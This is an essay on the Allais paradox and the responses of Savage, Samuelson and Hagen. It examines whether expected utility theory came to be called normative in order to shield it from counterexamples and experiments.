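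The remaining question was whether "the rational man" obeys the theory. Allais then argued that nobody can settle this by deriving the formula from axioms, because one can then ask whether a rational man obeys the axioms. Marschak, for one, had come close to defining rational behaviour as behaviour that satisfies them. Allais seems clearly right to me, since a person who thinks A and D are sensible choices has a reason to doubt independence.

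He then proposed a definition of his own, which he called abstract. According to Patrick Suppes's *Review of Maurice Allais, Critique des postulats et axioms de l'ecole americaine*, Allais's rational man pursues consistent ends by appropriate means, and only three important requirements follow from this:

- He can rank his options in order of preference.
- He uses objective probabilities when they are available. Allais thought of these as frequencies, and held that people who ignore them will not succeed in practice.
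- He respects dominance. If one lottery gives him at least as good a chance as another of reaching every level of payoff, and a better chance of reaching some level, he prefers it.

These requirements do not imply expected utility. Suppose someone scores each lottery by averaging its mean payoff with its worst possible payoff. A has a mean and a worst payoff of 100 million, so it scores 100. B has a mean of 139 million but may pay nothing, so it scores 69.5. C scores 5.5 and D scores 25, so she chooses A and D. Her scores rank the lotteries, she uses the stated probabilities, and she never prefers a dominated lottery, because better chances always raise the mean and never lower the worst payoff. The rule is crude, because a one-in-a-billion chance of getting nothing halves the score of an otherwise sure 100 million. This violates continuity as well as independence. Later theorists have found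 rules that satisfy continuity and still allow the choice of A and D.

Allais's opponents could answer that he had chosen a definition that suited him. Suppes remarked that, from a formal standpoint, axioms like Savage's also define rationality. Allais's definition has the advantage that his opponents accepted everything in it, so they disagreed with him only about whether rationality also requires independence. But someone who thinks it does will say that Allais's list is too short, and the list gives her no reason to change her mind.

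Mongin conjectures that Allais expected this answer and added the last step to meet it. In that step, Allais argued that if people cannot agree on a definition of rationality, they can look at how those whom everybody considers rational choose. He called this the "experimental definition of rationality". He held that many such people, when prudent and well aware of the probability calculus, choose A and D. The example therefore matters to his argument because of who makes the choices, since careless people choosing A and D would have added nothing to what he already claimed to know.

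This last step is also the easiest to attack. Like Daniel Bernoulli's appeal to experienced merchants, it requires deciding whose choices count, and a defender of the independence axiom may deny that anyone who chooses A and D is rational.

### Certainty and the complementarity of chances

Allais also gave reasons why a rational person might make these choices. The more obvious reason is the value of certainty. A prudent person may choose A to be sure of a large gain. Neither C nor D offers that certainty, so she may choose between them by a less cautious criterion, such as the average payoff, which is much higher for D.

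This kind of prudence differs from what economists call risk aversion, which a flattening utility curve can represent without violating independence. Allais's prudent person violates the axiom because losing 1 chance in 100 of winning matters more to her when she would otherwise be certain to win than when it reduces her chances from 11 in 100 to 10 in 100.

His other reason is that the chances in a lottery can complement each other. He gave this reason for the second counterexample, but it also applies to the first. In A, 11 chances in 100 of winning 100 million come with another 89 chances of winning the same sum, so she is certain to win. In C, the same 11 chances come with 89 chances of winning nothing. Allais thought the 11 chances need not be worth the same to her in A and C.

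Allais's argument is a reply to the usual case for independence, that prizes cannot complement each other if a person can never receive both. Allais could agree that she will receive only one prize, but she chooses before the draw, when she faces the whole set of chances. She can plan around a sure 100 million, for example by signing for a house, but not around 11 chances in 100 of winning it. A defender of independence would say that being able to plan is itself an outcome and belongs in the description of A. I think this is a fair answer for the house, but if we may redescribe the outcomes whenever a preference breaks the axiom, no choice will ever break it.

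Mongin finds the argument from complementarity less natural than the one from certainty. A person choosing between A and B has no reason to compare A with C, so she is more likely to think of complementarity afterwards, when she tries to justify her choice. The argument from complementarity is more general, however, because it can apply where no option is certain.

Georges Morlat, a French economic engineer, had produced such a case at the Paris conference. In one choice, a person can accept

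- a 1 percent chance of the guillotine, a 49 percent chance of 1,000 francs and a 50 percent chance of 2,000 francs, or
- a 2 percent chance of the guillotine, a 48 percent chance of 1,000 francs and a 50 percent chance of a million francs.

In the other choice, the options are

- a 49 percent chance of the guillotine, a 1 percent chance of 1,000 francs and a 50 percent chance of 2,000 francs, or
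- a 50 percent chance of the guillotine and a 50 percent chance of a million francs.

Morlat said that many reasonable men choose the lower risk of death in the first case and the million francs in the second, because risks of 49 and 50 percent seem very similar. In both cases, taking the million raises the risk of death by one percentage point, so these preferences violate expected utility even though no option is safe. As far as Mongin knows, Allais never mentioned the example, though it would have helped his argument.

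### Permission to violate, or a duty

Allais's argument could have a weak conclusion, that a rational person may depart from expected utility, or a strong one, that in some circumstances she must, so that obeying the theory would be irrational. Allais did not say plainly which he meant, but he was clearly drawn to the strong one. He wrote that some implications of the axiom may be "quite irrational in certain psychological situations" (as translated in Szpiro's *A Million for Sure*). Mongin points to a similar passage in the 1953 article about a very prudent person for whom the psychological value of money still rises significantly at around 100 million.

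Allais's two reasons support only the weak conclusion that rational people may violate expected utility, not that they should. Economists treat someone who dislikes risk and someone who enjoys it as equally rational, provided that each is consistent. Mongin argues that giving extra weight to certainty, or attending to how chances combine, is a similar attitude, which rationality neither requires nor forbids. The abstract definition of rationality also supports only the weak conclusion, because if it is too weak to imply expected utility, it is also too weak to imply that anyone should violate it.

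The weak conclusion still mattered because Samuelson had claimed at the conference that the axioms follow from the notion of rationality under risk. One rational person who chooses A and D is enough to refute that claim.

### Judging the person instead of the choice

Mongin thinks Allais had a further, implicit argument. In the 1953 article, Allais describes his subjects as prudent, reasonable and generally considered rational. These words describe people, whereas economists usually call a set of choices rational if they are consistent with one another. On Mongin's reading, Allais thought a rational person tries to make her particular choices follow general rules of conduct that she is prepared to defend. She has thought the matter through and does not change her mind when an opponent challenges her. Allais gave himself as an example.

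Two people might both choose A and D. The first follows the rule "never gamble with a fortune you can have for certain, and otherwise go for the best average", and stands by it after someone shows her the algebra. The second chooses on a whim and regrets it once he sees the contradiction. A theory based only on choices must treat them alike, but Allais, as Mongin understands him, would call only the first rational. In *Le paradoxe d'Allais*, Mongin (2014) had already drawn the general lesson that observed behaviour is informative only if the people concerned are prepared, on reflection, to endorse it.

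This reading comes closer to supporting the strong conclusion. If the first person's rule permits only A and D, then choosing A and C would be irrational for her because it would break a rule that she accepts on reflection. But the rule has to exclude the choices that fit expected utility. A person whose rule is merely "be careful with large sums" could choose A and C without breaking it. Mongin doubts that Allais worked through these conditions.

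Even then the conclusion holds only for people with such a rule. Someone who has considered independence and adopted it as her own rule would be just as irrational if she chose A and D. Savage had adopted independence in this way. He and Allais appealed to much the same test, the considered judgment of a reflective person, but expected different results from it.

### The 1952 poll

Allais tried to collect such judgments. Later in 1952 he posted a long questionnaire to selected correspondents and gave a shorter version to the members of his Paris seminar. He chose 101 of the replies for analysis, although the two groups Mongin reports, 53 from the post and 49 from the seminar, add up to 102. He published the questions in *La psychologie de l'homme rationnel devant le risque* (Allais, 1953). He did not begin the statistical analysis until the 1970s and published the results in 1979, calling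 them "selected findings".

In those findings, 46 percent of the answers to the two choices violated expected utility, a lower share than for the other counterexamples in the questionnaire. The economist Bertrand Munier wrote in 1991 that about 65 percent of the colleagues and students Allais asked chose A and D, as Savage had at first. The passage appears in Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022). I do not see how to reconcile the two figures, but the one Allais published himself seems safer.

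The poll has several defects as evidence about how people choose:

- Allais followed no rigorous principle in selecting the respondents, and the two groups did not answer exactly the same questions.
- The fortunes were imaginary. This matters, because Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, found in data from 81 experiments that the pattern is more likely when payoffs are large and hypothetical.
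- Most of the questions had another purpose. Allais wanted to measure how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, so he asked, for instance, whether they preferred an inheritance of 10 million to none more strongly than 150 million to 10 million.
- He published little more than proportions and averages, and gave the counterexamples about a dozen lines in a note.

Ward Edwards, the psychologist who had criticized the Mosteller–Nogee experiment, dismissed the questionnaire as unusable in 1954.

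Allais could have answered the complaint about selection by saying that he wanted rational respondents, not typical ones. He had approached decision theorists and students of the École des Mines, an elite engineering school, assuming that such people could formulate rules for risky choices. Critics mocked him for confusing rationality with passing exams. The 46 percent figure also supports his argument less than it first seems to. If his respondents were as rational as he supposed, rational people disagreed, and more than half of them made choices that expected utility allows. This is consistent with the claim that a rational person may choose A and D, but it doesn't support the claim that she must.

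The poll also did not test whether respondents would keep their choices once they understood the conflict with independence, so its results don't show how many of the 46 percent were following a considered rule and how many would have changed an answer, as Savage did.

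## Savage's and Samuelson's answers to Allais

At the Paris conference in May 1952, Savage presented his axioms as principles of conduct that nobody would want to violate deliberately. Jallais and colleagues report that Allais gave Savage his choice problems at a private lunch during the conference, and that Savage's answers violated expected utility theory. Two years later, in *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage explained why he had changed one of those answers.

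### The table of a hundred tickets

Savage restated the choices with $500,000 in place of Allais's 100 million francs and $2.5 million in place of 500 million. He reported that he had at first preferred A to B and D to C, and still felt drawn to those preferences. He then described one way to carry out the four gambles, in which an organizer numbers a hundred tickets, draws one at random and pays the amount below.

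| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | 0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 |
| D | 0 | $2,500,000 | 0 |

The probabilities are the ones Allais gave. For example, D pays 2.5 million on ten tickets out of a hundred and nothing on the other ninety.

If the ticket drawn is between 12 and 100, A and B both pay 500,000 dollars, and C and D both pay nothing. Those 89 tickets seem to give a person no reason to favour A over B or C over D, or the reverse. On tickets 1 to 11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. In both choices she is therefore comparing 500,000 dollars for certain with ten chances in eleven of 2.5 million, so she should choose either A and C or B and D.

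Savage found that he preferred the certain sum, so he kept A and switched from D to C. The table did not determine which preference he should give up, since switching from A to B would also have made them consistent. He chose solely by his own taste for the 500,000 dollars.

Savage wrote that in reversing this preference he had "corrected an error" (quoted in The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage*, 2010). He granted that preferences are subjective and so, in one sense, cannot be mistaken, but he thought they could be in a subtler sense. His example was a man buying a car who is tempted to add a radio for a little over ninety dollars, which seems small next to the price of the car. The man then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend that much on a radio for it. He has made a mistake by his own standards, because he let the price of the car affect his decision about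 the radio.

Savage's analogy works only if the 89 shared tickets are like the price of the car, and Allais would not have agreed that they are. Savage compared the options one column at a time, so the last column did not affect the choice. Someone who compares whole rows notices that A pays 500,000 dollars on every ticket and that no other option guarantees anything. For her, the last column is most of the reason to choose A. Both methods use all the information in the table, so Savage needed a reason to trust the comparison by columns.

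### Norms that a person accepts on reflection

Savage gave the same reason for accepting the sure-thing principle as for all his postulates, that on careful thought he wanted to obey it. He never claimed to derive them from logic, which he thought gives little guidance under uncertainty. When he introduced them, he told the reader to "ask yourself whether you try to behave in accordance with them", or how you would react if you noticed yourself violating them.

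Savage held that anyone who has tentatively accepted a normative theory must study the situations in which it seems to lead her astray, and decide in each whether to keep her first impression or accept what the theory implies. He thought deduction would usually be of little help in deciding. When Daniel Bernoulli considered the coin game, he kept his judgement that nobody should pay a fortune to play and gave up the theory that a gamble is worth its average payoff. Savage instead revised his judgement of Allais's choices to fit expected utility theory.

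Mongin points out that moral philosophers have long worked in the same way, seeking reflective equilibrium. John Rawls gave this name to the state a person reaches when her general principles and her judgements about particular cases agree, after she has revised both. Suppose she believes that one must never break a promise, and then finds an injured stranger on her way to a lunch she has promised to attend. She can add an exception to her principle, or she can decide that she ought to go to lunch. Most people would add the exception, but in other cases they might let the principle overrule their first reaction.

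Savage used a simple form of this method. He knew the principle in advance and examined it by introspection, without weighing it against competing principles as a moral philosopher usually would. Allais had a competing principle, that you should take a fortune if you can have it for certain. Savage did not say how he would have compared the two principles.

Savage wrote that anyone who, after thorough deliberation, keeps a pair of preferences that conflicts with the sure-thing principle "must abandon, or modify, the principle", because such a conflict is intolerable in a normative theory. A considered choice of A and D is therefore evidence against the theory, but a hasty one is not. Allais had considered the matter at length and stood by his choices, so by Savage's test Allais should have rejected the principle.

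Savage could accept this without giving up the principle himself. He insisted that, until someone showed otherwise, "we must be prepared to find reasoning inadequate to bring about complete agreement". But then his theory is normative only for people who accept it on reflection, which is much weaker than Samuelson's claim that the axioms follow from the notion of rationality under risk.

It also makes the theory depend on facts about people. Many decision theorists have thought that evidence of people violating the postulates has no bearing on Savage's argument. Shafer disagrees because he thinks the argument relies heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted. His general point is hard to reject, because if the postulates bind those who accept them after reflection, it matters how many people would accept them.

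A person can sometimes remove the conflict by describing the outcomes in more detail. Savage discusses a flier who risks his life in a stunt, apparently for nothing. If the flier needs to convince his colleagues of his courage, the stunt is a form of advertising, and his choice fits the theory. If he only needs to prove his courage to himself, Savage finds the explanation less convincing. He admits that there is no firm rule for deciding when such explanations make the theory true by definition.

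Someone could defend choosing A and D by counting a loss under B as worse than a loss under D. If she chooses B and the organizer draws ticket 1, she wins nothing and has to live with having turned down a certain half million, whereas if she chooses D and loses, she was likely to lose anyway. On this view, B and D have different outcomes on ticket 1, so she can choose A and D without violating the sure-thing principle. Savage instead treated the two losses as the same outcome and concluded that his own preference was wrong, which at least let him learn something from the principle.

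### Samuelson's argument from the order of events

Samuelson had been sceptical of expected utility, which he regarded as a convenient approximation. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility*, one sentence in a 1950 letter from Savage persuaded him. Savage wrote that any sane person would prefer one action to another if its consequence is never worse and is better in some possible event. In his book, Savage mentions a serious critic, probably Samuelson, who had found von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms arbitrary until he saw that parts of them follow from the sure-thing principle.

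Allais accepted this principle for sums of money, since he required a rational man to respect dominance, but he denied that it holds when the consequences are themselves lotteries. Savage considered the same objection in his book and replied that a cash prize is to a large extent a lottery ticket too. A person who receives a thousand dollars is uncertain what will become of her, just as she is when she receives a valuable ticket. If she accepts the principle for cash, she has no obvious reason to reject it for tickets.

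Savage then suggested an answer the critic could give. A larger sum of money is at least as good as a smaller one in an especially definite sense, because its owner can always quietly throw the difference away, but one cannot turn a preferred lottery ticket into a less preferred one this way. Savage said he had never heard anyone give this answer, and he did not endorse it, but it explains how someone could consistently accept dominance for money and doubt independence for lotteries.

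At the conference, Samuelson gave a further argument for independence, which he repeated briefly in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (Samuelson 1952). Applied to Allais's example, the argument treats each gamble as having two stages. The first draw leads with probability 89 percent to a fixed result, which is the same whatever the person has chosen. With probability 11 percent it leads to the prize she has chosen, which is either 100 million francs or the lottery L, which pays 500 million with ten chances in eleven. Her choice makes a difference only in the second case, so she should consider only that case, where she is choosing between 100 million and L. She should therefore choose whichever of these she prefers on its own, whether the fixed result is 100 million or nothing.

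Mongin finds that Allais was the only participant to stress that this argument depends on the order of events. Samuelson uses what the person would want after the first draw to settle what she should want before it. But before the draw she still has 89 chances of the fixed result, and Allais thought these might complement the other 11. He wrote in 1953 that reasoning from the position after the draw "eliminates an essential component", the way the chances combine.

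Savage's book also answers another argument based on complementarity. A critic had imagined someone who would rather live on K rations, the US Army's packaged meals, than on two ounces of the best caviar per meal. This person might still enjoy a lottery that gave him, at each meal, caviar with probability one tenth and K rations otherwise. Savage agreed, but replied that the prizes in this lottery are mixed diets, not a steady diet of either food. The person likes the mixture because he eats both foods, whereas the winner of one of Allais's lotteries receives only one prize.

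Allais, however, was concerned with how the chances combine before the draw. A person choosing between C and D will probably win nothing, so she feels free to try for the larger prize. If the first draw then goes her way, she can have 100 million for certain, and she becomes cautious. Allais can say that each attitude is reasonable at the time she has it.

To rule this out, Samuelson needs the further premise that a rational person chooses in advance what she would choose after the first draw. The premise is attractive because a person who has committed to D will wish she had chosen C if the first draw goes her way. But it requires her plans to be consistent over time, which does not follow from the fact that her choice makes no difference if the draw goes the other way. Theorists later developed the premise into separate arguments for the axioms. Samuelson's article does not mention Allais's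 objection.

### Hagen's rearranged tickets

Savage had offered his table as only one way of carrying out the gambles. In 1972 the Norwegian economist Ole Hagen offered another. He left A, B and C as they were and moved the ten winning tickets of D from 2–11 to 91–100.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
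| B | 0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | $2,500,000 |

D now pays on tickets 91 to 100 instead of tickets 2 to 11, so it still gives a 10 percent chance of 2.5 million dollars. But the choice between C and D no longer matches the choice between A and B. Tickets 12 to 90 still drop out of both choices. On tickets 91 to 100, A and B pay the same, while C pays nothing and D pays 2.5 million. On tickets 2 to 11, B pays 2.5 million and D pays nothing. Savage's argument that a person faces the same decision twice therefore does not work for this table.

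The sure-thing principle even allows choosing A and D here. Suppose a woman scores each option by adding up points for the prize on each ticket. She gives 1 point to 500,000 dollars and 1.05 points to 2.5 million, and doubles the points on tickets above 90, which she considers lucky. A beats B by 11 points to 10.5 on the first eleven tickets, and they tie on the rest. D beats C by 21 points to 11. Because she scores each ticket separately, tickets that pay the same under both options cancel out, as the sure-thing principle requires.

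Hagen's objection therefore shows that the principle alone does not rule out choosing A and D. Allais described his options by their chances, not by tickets, and Savage picked an arrangement of tickets that suited his argument. Savage also needs the premise that a person's preferences depend only on the chance of each prize. The woman with the lucky numbers violates this premise, because she prefers D to C in Hagen's table but C to D in Savage's, where D scores only 10.5 points.

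With this premise, a defender of Savage can answer Hagen. Suppose someone who cares only about the chances chooses A, and prefers D to C in Hagen's table. D gives the same chances in both tables, so she must find the two versions of D equally good. If her preferences are transitive, she must also prefer D to C in Savage's table, where choosing A and D violates the sure-thing principle. Savage therefore needs only one arrangement in which the choices match. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) accordingly suggests refocusing the dispute between Savage and Allais on transitivity and the principle that only the chances matter.

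Allais could hardly reject that principle, since he stated his own example purely in terms of chances. He could still reject the sure-thing principle as Savage applied it. A person who cares only about the chances does not care which ticket wins which prize, so she may see no reason to compare the options ticket by ticket. To her, the 89 shared tickets in Savage's table result from how the organizer numbered them.

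Mongin finds the same weakness in Samuelson's argument, which also relies on a convenient arrangement of the tickets. Suppose one option pays 100 million francs on tickets 1 to 11 and the other gives the lottery L on tickets 2 to 12. Each gives the fixed result on its remaining tickets. On ticket 1 the person compares 100 million with the fixed result, and on ticket 12 the fixed result with L. The fixed result no longer cancels out, though the chances are unchanged. The defender can give the same answer as before.

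So Savage's argument still holds with the added premise, but the effect of his table on readers is weaker evidence than it first seemed. Readers may feel that they have to change their minds when they see his arrangement but not when they see Hagen's, although the options are equivalent. A defender can reply that Savage's arrangement makes it easier to notice something that is true of the options however they are arranged. Someone who wants to rely on her considered judgement should look at both arrangements.

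### What Savage's change of mind can establish

Savage's reversal is good evidence that a thoughtful person can choose A and D, see that these choices conflict with a principle he holds, and come to regard one of them as a mistake. Savage did so even though his original answer still attracted him. Allais therefore could not assume that intelligent people would defend their first answers.

Savage's change of mind is weak evidence that everyone else should change theirs. He had spent years on a theory that depended on the sure-thing principle, so he had a strong motive to find his original preference mistaken. Allais had an equally strong motive to keep his, and he did. Each could accuse the other of not having reflected well enough. To conclude that anyone who chooses A and D is making an error, Savage would have had to assume that others who thought as carefully as he did would agree with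 him. Psychologists and management researchers later tested that assumption.

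## Was expected utility called normative in order to save it?

In 1948 Savage and Friedman offered expected utility as a prediction of what people do. By 1954 Savage was using it to correct his own choices. Supporters of a theory that fails as a prediction can save it by calling it a norm, because a norm isn't refuted when people break it. Several historians and philosophers think expected utility survived Allais's challenge this way.

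### The thesis of a normative retreat

Mongin gives the name "normative retreat" to the thesis that von Neumann and Morgenstern's early followers took expected utility theory as a description of behaviour and changed their minds only when Allais showed them choices it could not describe. He finds the thesis in a 2000 article by the philosopher Francesco Guala, in the 2008 paper by Jallais and colleagues, in another 2008 paper by Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde and Raphaël Giraud, and, in a milder form, in the work of Floris Heukelom. He suspects that decision theorists had long been telling each other this story.

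Guala agrees with Mongin that Allais meant his example as a normative objection, and tries to explain how economists could justify setting it aside. As Jallais and colleagues report his argument, he compares these economists to the mathematicians whom Imre Lakatos accused of "monster-barring", or saving a theorem by refusing to count an awkward example as a real one. On this account, a choice that violates expected utility counts against the theory only if a rival theory with a different idea of rationality can make sense of it. Jallais and colleagues add that this strategy requires theorists to move at will between the normative and descriptive parts of their theory, so that they can use the norm to call a choice nonsensical when it refutes the description.

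The historical evidence is mainly about Savage. Jallais and colleagues write that he moved from a positive to a normative understanding of the theory after Allais tested him. They cite Friedman and Savage's *The Expected-Utility Hypothesis and the Measurability of Utility*, which appeared in December 1952, seven months after the Paris lunch. In 1948 Friedman and Savage had said that it did not matter what people thought they were doing when they bought insurance. In the 1952 paper they described independence as having an appeal "unique among maxims for wise action". In his 1954 book, Savage called his postulates crude and shallow as a predictive theory. He seems to have given up the descriptive claim after violating it himself.

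The thesis combines three claims that each need their own evidence. The first is that the theory's supporters invented the normative reading to answer Allais. The second is that Savage himself switched from a descriptive to a normative reading because of Allais. The third is that the normative label later protected the theory from experimental evidence.

### Marschak and the letters of 1950

Marschak published the normative reading in 1950, two years before anyone saw Allais's choices. He wrote that an advisable decision must obey logic and arithmetic, but that we also need further rules to "prolong" logic and arithmetic into the realm of decision. The next year he called the search for norms of reasonable behaviour a problem in logic, "a normative, not a descriptive, problem". Both passages appear in Zappia's *Uncertainty goes mainstream*, a history of how economists came to accept Savage's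 theory.

Marschak also gave an argument, though perhaps a poor one, for why people ought to maximize expected utility. He claimed that someone who does so in every one of a long series of decisions will almost certainly do better than someone who follows another rule. Jallais and colleagues remark that the assumptions he needed were not very plausible, and Allais replied that most risky decisions are isolated events, for which the long run is irrelevant.

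Marschak's opponents also understood him to be proposing a norm. In a Christmas letter of 1950, seventeen months before the Paris conference, William Baumol complained to the English economist George Shackle that Marschak thought "rationality requires us to maximise" the average utility of a prospect even when the decision will never be repeated.

Samuelson was another early opponent. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati 2016) reports that he wrote three papers against von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms between mid-April and early May 1950. From May to September he exchanged letters with Savage, Friedman and Marschak. Baumol also took part, and according to *Measuring Utility* (Moscati 2018), the five men argued over what the theory assumes and whether rational behaviour under risk requires those assumptions. Mongin notes that Samuelson's earlier view of preferences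 among lotteries resembled Allais's abstract definition of rationality, which includes an order of preference and dominance but not independence. Samuelson later opposed Allais's position in Paris.

The sentence from Savage that reportedly changed his mind, about what "any sane preferer" would choose, leads to independence if one allows lotteries as consequences. Suppose someone prefers lottery p to lottery q, and let r be any other lottery. She can choose between two actions, and a coin toss decides what she gets:

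- Action I gives her q on heads and r on tails.
- Action II gives her p on heads and r on tails.

Action II is better on heads and the same on tails, so a sane person would choose it. This is the independence axiom for an even mixture, and a biased coin extends it to other proportions.

Samuelson remembered the letter differently. In a 1965 note, which Jallais and colleagues quote, he wrote that Savage had shown him he could "make book against myself", meaning accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. He added that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had made a similar argument before 1930. Savage may well have used both the betting argument and the one about the sane preferer. The sentence about the sane preferer is safer evidence because it dates from 1950, fifteen years before the recollection. On either account, Savage persuaded Samuelson with an argument about how a sane person would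 choose, not with evidence about how people do choose.

Samuelson had little respect for the theory as a description. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* quotes his reply to Friedman and Savage's explanation of why people buy lottery tickets: "there's as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal".

### What the speakers said in Paris

The French national research centre, the CNRS, held the Paris conference from 12 to 17 May 1952. Nearly all the American participants defended expected utility, as did the Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch mildly favoured it. The opponents were essentially three French economic engineers, Allais, Pierre Massé and Georges Morlat. The mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud edited the proceedings and included the discussions, so we can check what each side claimed.

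According to Mongin, who studied the volume in detail, Marschak distinguished the descriptive from the normative use of the theory early in the conference and defended only the normative one. He found the theory "too rigid" as a description and thought it would need to become part of a theory of stochastic preference, in which the same person may choose differently on different occasions. He also thought people should be taught to use the theory.

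Savage claimed only that real behaviour would sometimes agree with his principles. Allais replied that the discussion could not be about real men, since Savage "freely concedes his theory is not applicable to them", and Savage did not object. Samuelson said more bluntly that the theory was "rather insignificant" for explaining the behaviour of real people, and that he had given up its empirical validity and would defend "its normative interest". Allais was delighted, and declared that the only problem was whether a rational man should follow the theory.

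Only Friedman made a sustained attempt to discuss expected utility theory as an empirical generalization. His paper largely repeated what he and Savage had written in 1948 and drew only a few terse comments.

The proceedings never mention the Allais paradox. Allais wrote it up that summer in a memoir. Guilbaud included the memoir in the same volume, so many readers assumed that Allais had presented the paradox at the conference.

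A defender of the retreat thesis could still object that some of the speakers already knew of the paradox. Allais had put his questions to Savage over lunch, and Jallais and colleagues find that he also caught Shackle, de Finetti and the French economist Edmond Malinvaud. Massé and Morlat had presented their own counterexamples in the sessions. Samuelson may have given up the descriptive claim because he had heard about some of this. The conference record alone is not enough to rule that out, but the documents of 1950 make it unlikely. Marschak had already called the theory a norm in print, and Savage had already convinced Samuelson with a normative argument.

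Jallais and colleagues also suggest that the Americans left the normative question aside and explored only the theory's empirical consequences. They rely on Samuelson's remark that, from a purely deductive point of view, one can no more argue about axioms than about tastes. But Samuelson said this about a page after dismissing the theory as an explanation of real behaviour. He probably meant only that nobody can prove an axiom by deduction, and there are other ways to recommend one. The claim that the Americans invented the normative reading to answer Allais is therefore false.

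### When Savage moved from description to norm

Savage did change his position, but he had started before he met Allais's problems. In March 1949, while he was giving a lecture on game theory at the Cowles Commission, it occurred to him that probabilities could be derived from a person's choices, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived utilities. He presented the idea at a meeting in Boulder, Colorado, at the end of that summer. The printed summary, which Zappia quotes, begins from plausible assumptions about a "reasonable" individual and says that the resulting probabilities make clear how the individual "should act in the face of uncertainty". This was a year after his paper with Friedman on insurance and gambling.

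In *Psychological Probabilities*, a RAND paper of the same week, Savage (1949) hoped that the idea would be useful for the foundations of statistical inference. His new subject probably explains much of the change. In 1948 he was helping an economist explain why people buy insurance, but he wrote his 1954 book for statisticians. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, describes the book's aim as teaching statisticians to behave like rational economic agents.

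Savage took this idea of statistics from Abraham Wald, who had belonged to the same wartime research group at Columbia. Wald thought the solution to a statistical problem had to tell the statistician what to do. In 1943 a navy captain, Garret Schuyler, complained that statisticians made him fire thousands of shells to compare two methods of firing, although an experienced ordnance expert could often see after a few hundred rounds which was better. Wald devised a test that tells the experimenter after each round whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or fire again. Such a rule is meant to improve on what officers already do, so nobody would reject it on the grounds that officers do not follow it.

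The December 1952 paper fits this explanation better than the view that Savage was retreating. In a footnote, Friedman and Savage distinguish the economic behaviour of "men at large" from statistical theory. For statistical theory, they say, the maxim must also be acceptable to the people who make such decisions, as a guide to wise behaviour. Savage could thus hold both readings and use them for different purposes. In the rest of the paper, he and Friedman still defend expected utility as an empirical hypothesis, although Savage had violated it himself in May. He would probably not have published this defence if the lunch had convinced him that the descriptive claim was hopeless.

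The contrast between the 1948 paper and the 1954 book also exaggerates how much Savage's view changed, because he wrote the paper with Friedman and the book alone. Friedman was still defending the descriptive claim in Paris and afterwards, so some of the difference between the two works may be a difference between his views and Savage's.

Moscati concludes that the 1950 letters that converted Samuelson to expected utility also led Savage to revise his original reasons for supporting the theory. One can call this a retreat, but it was a response to his colleagues' criticism, not to experimental evidence. The main experiment at the time was Mosteller and Nogee's dice game, and its results were mildly favourable to the theory.

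Allais's influence on Savage came later and was narrower. Savage had already adopted the postulates as a norm, and Allais made him explain what a person should do when she finds she has violated a norm she accepts. Savage answered with the table of a hundred tickets. Mongin seems right to conclude that if Savage changed his mind, the change was well advanced by May 1952.

### Koopmans and the definition of rational behaviour

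Tjalling Koopmans, who had succeeded Marschak as director of the Cowles Commission, did much to spread Savage's theory among economists. Savage wrote to de Finetti in 1961 that this began when Koopmans heard the lecture of March 1949, was enthusiastic, and called a seminar on the idea for the next morning. Savage resented this because he wanted to work it out himself. Koopmans replied that Savage was notorious for neglecting his own good ideas, and made him promise to report on it at Boulder.

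In 1955 Koopmans took Marschak's place at a conference on business expectations in Pittsburgh. One of the main theoretical papers was by Shackle, who held that probabilities do not apply to decisions a person makes only once. Koopmans said that he would have liked more attention to Savage's axioms. Allais had published his objection to one of Savage's postulates in 1953, but in *Three Essays on the State of Economic Science* (1957) Koopmans praised the strength of Savage's results and saw nothing to object to in the postulates, which he took to require "mere consistency and sharpness of preferences".

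Koopmans wanted economists to test postulates empirically, and in Pittsburgh he suggested studies that could decide between Savage and Shackle, so he did not use the word "normative" to keep experimenters away. But he presented the postulates as mere consistency, and a reader who accepted this would consider anyone who violated them inconsistent without hearing Allais's reasons.

Zappia thinks the connection with Cowles was crucial to the theory's success, though he admits that the archival evidence is scattered. Giocoli adds other causes, such as the transformation of American business schools after the war. He also finds the success odd, because Savage's book had, by his own admission, failed to put traditional statistical methods on a new foundation, and yet economists made its theory their standard account of rationality.

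### Whether the label shielded the theory from experiments

The normative reading was older than the paradox, but there is some evidence that economists later used it as an excuse. Jallais and colleagues report that by the end of the 1950s most people regarded the paradox as an anecdote, perhaps because it seemed acceptable to dismiss choices that one could not defend as rational. According to Zappia, economists granted that Ellsberg's 1961 results were empirically interesting but considered them irrelevant to the norm. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1958 that nobody could any longer defend the assumption that people's subjective probabilities add up as ordinary probabilities do, but even he did not question Savage's theory as a norm.

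Many supporters, however, did not think they had to call the theory normative to save it. In the early 1960s Trenery Dolbear ran an experiment at Yale to measure people's utility of money from their choices among small gambles, and Marschak ran another with Gordon Becker and Morris DeGroot. Moscati reports that all of them took their results to support expected utility as an approximate description. Marschak had called the theory too rigid for that purpose in Paris in 1952, so he was now claiming more for it.

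Mongin offers another reason why it took so long to test Allais's choices properly. Psychologists ran most of the experiments, and they wanted to measure utilities rather than test single axioms. They left counterexamples like Allais's to the theorists, who paid little attention to whether people chose that way.

Calling expected utility normative did not save it as a description of behavior. From the mid-1960s, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic, Amos Tversky and others found that people violate the theory in regular patterns. Between 1974 and 1985, Uday Karmarkar, Richard de Neufville, Paul Schoemaker and their co-authors measured people's utilities by several methods that should give the same results if the theory is true, but the results differed. Economists and psychologists then developed rival theories of how people choose.

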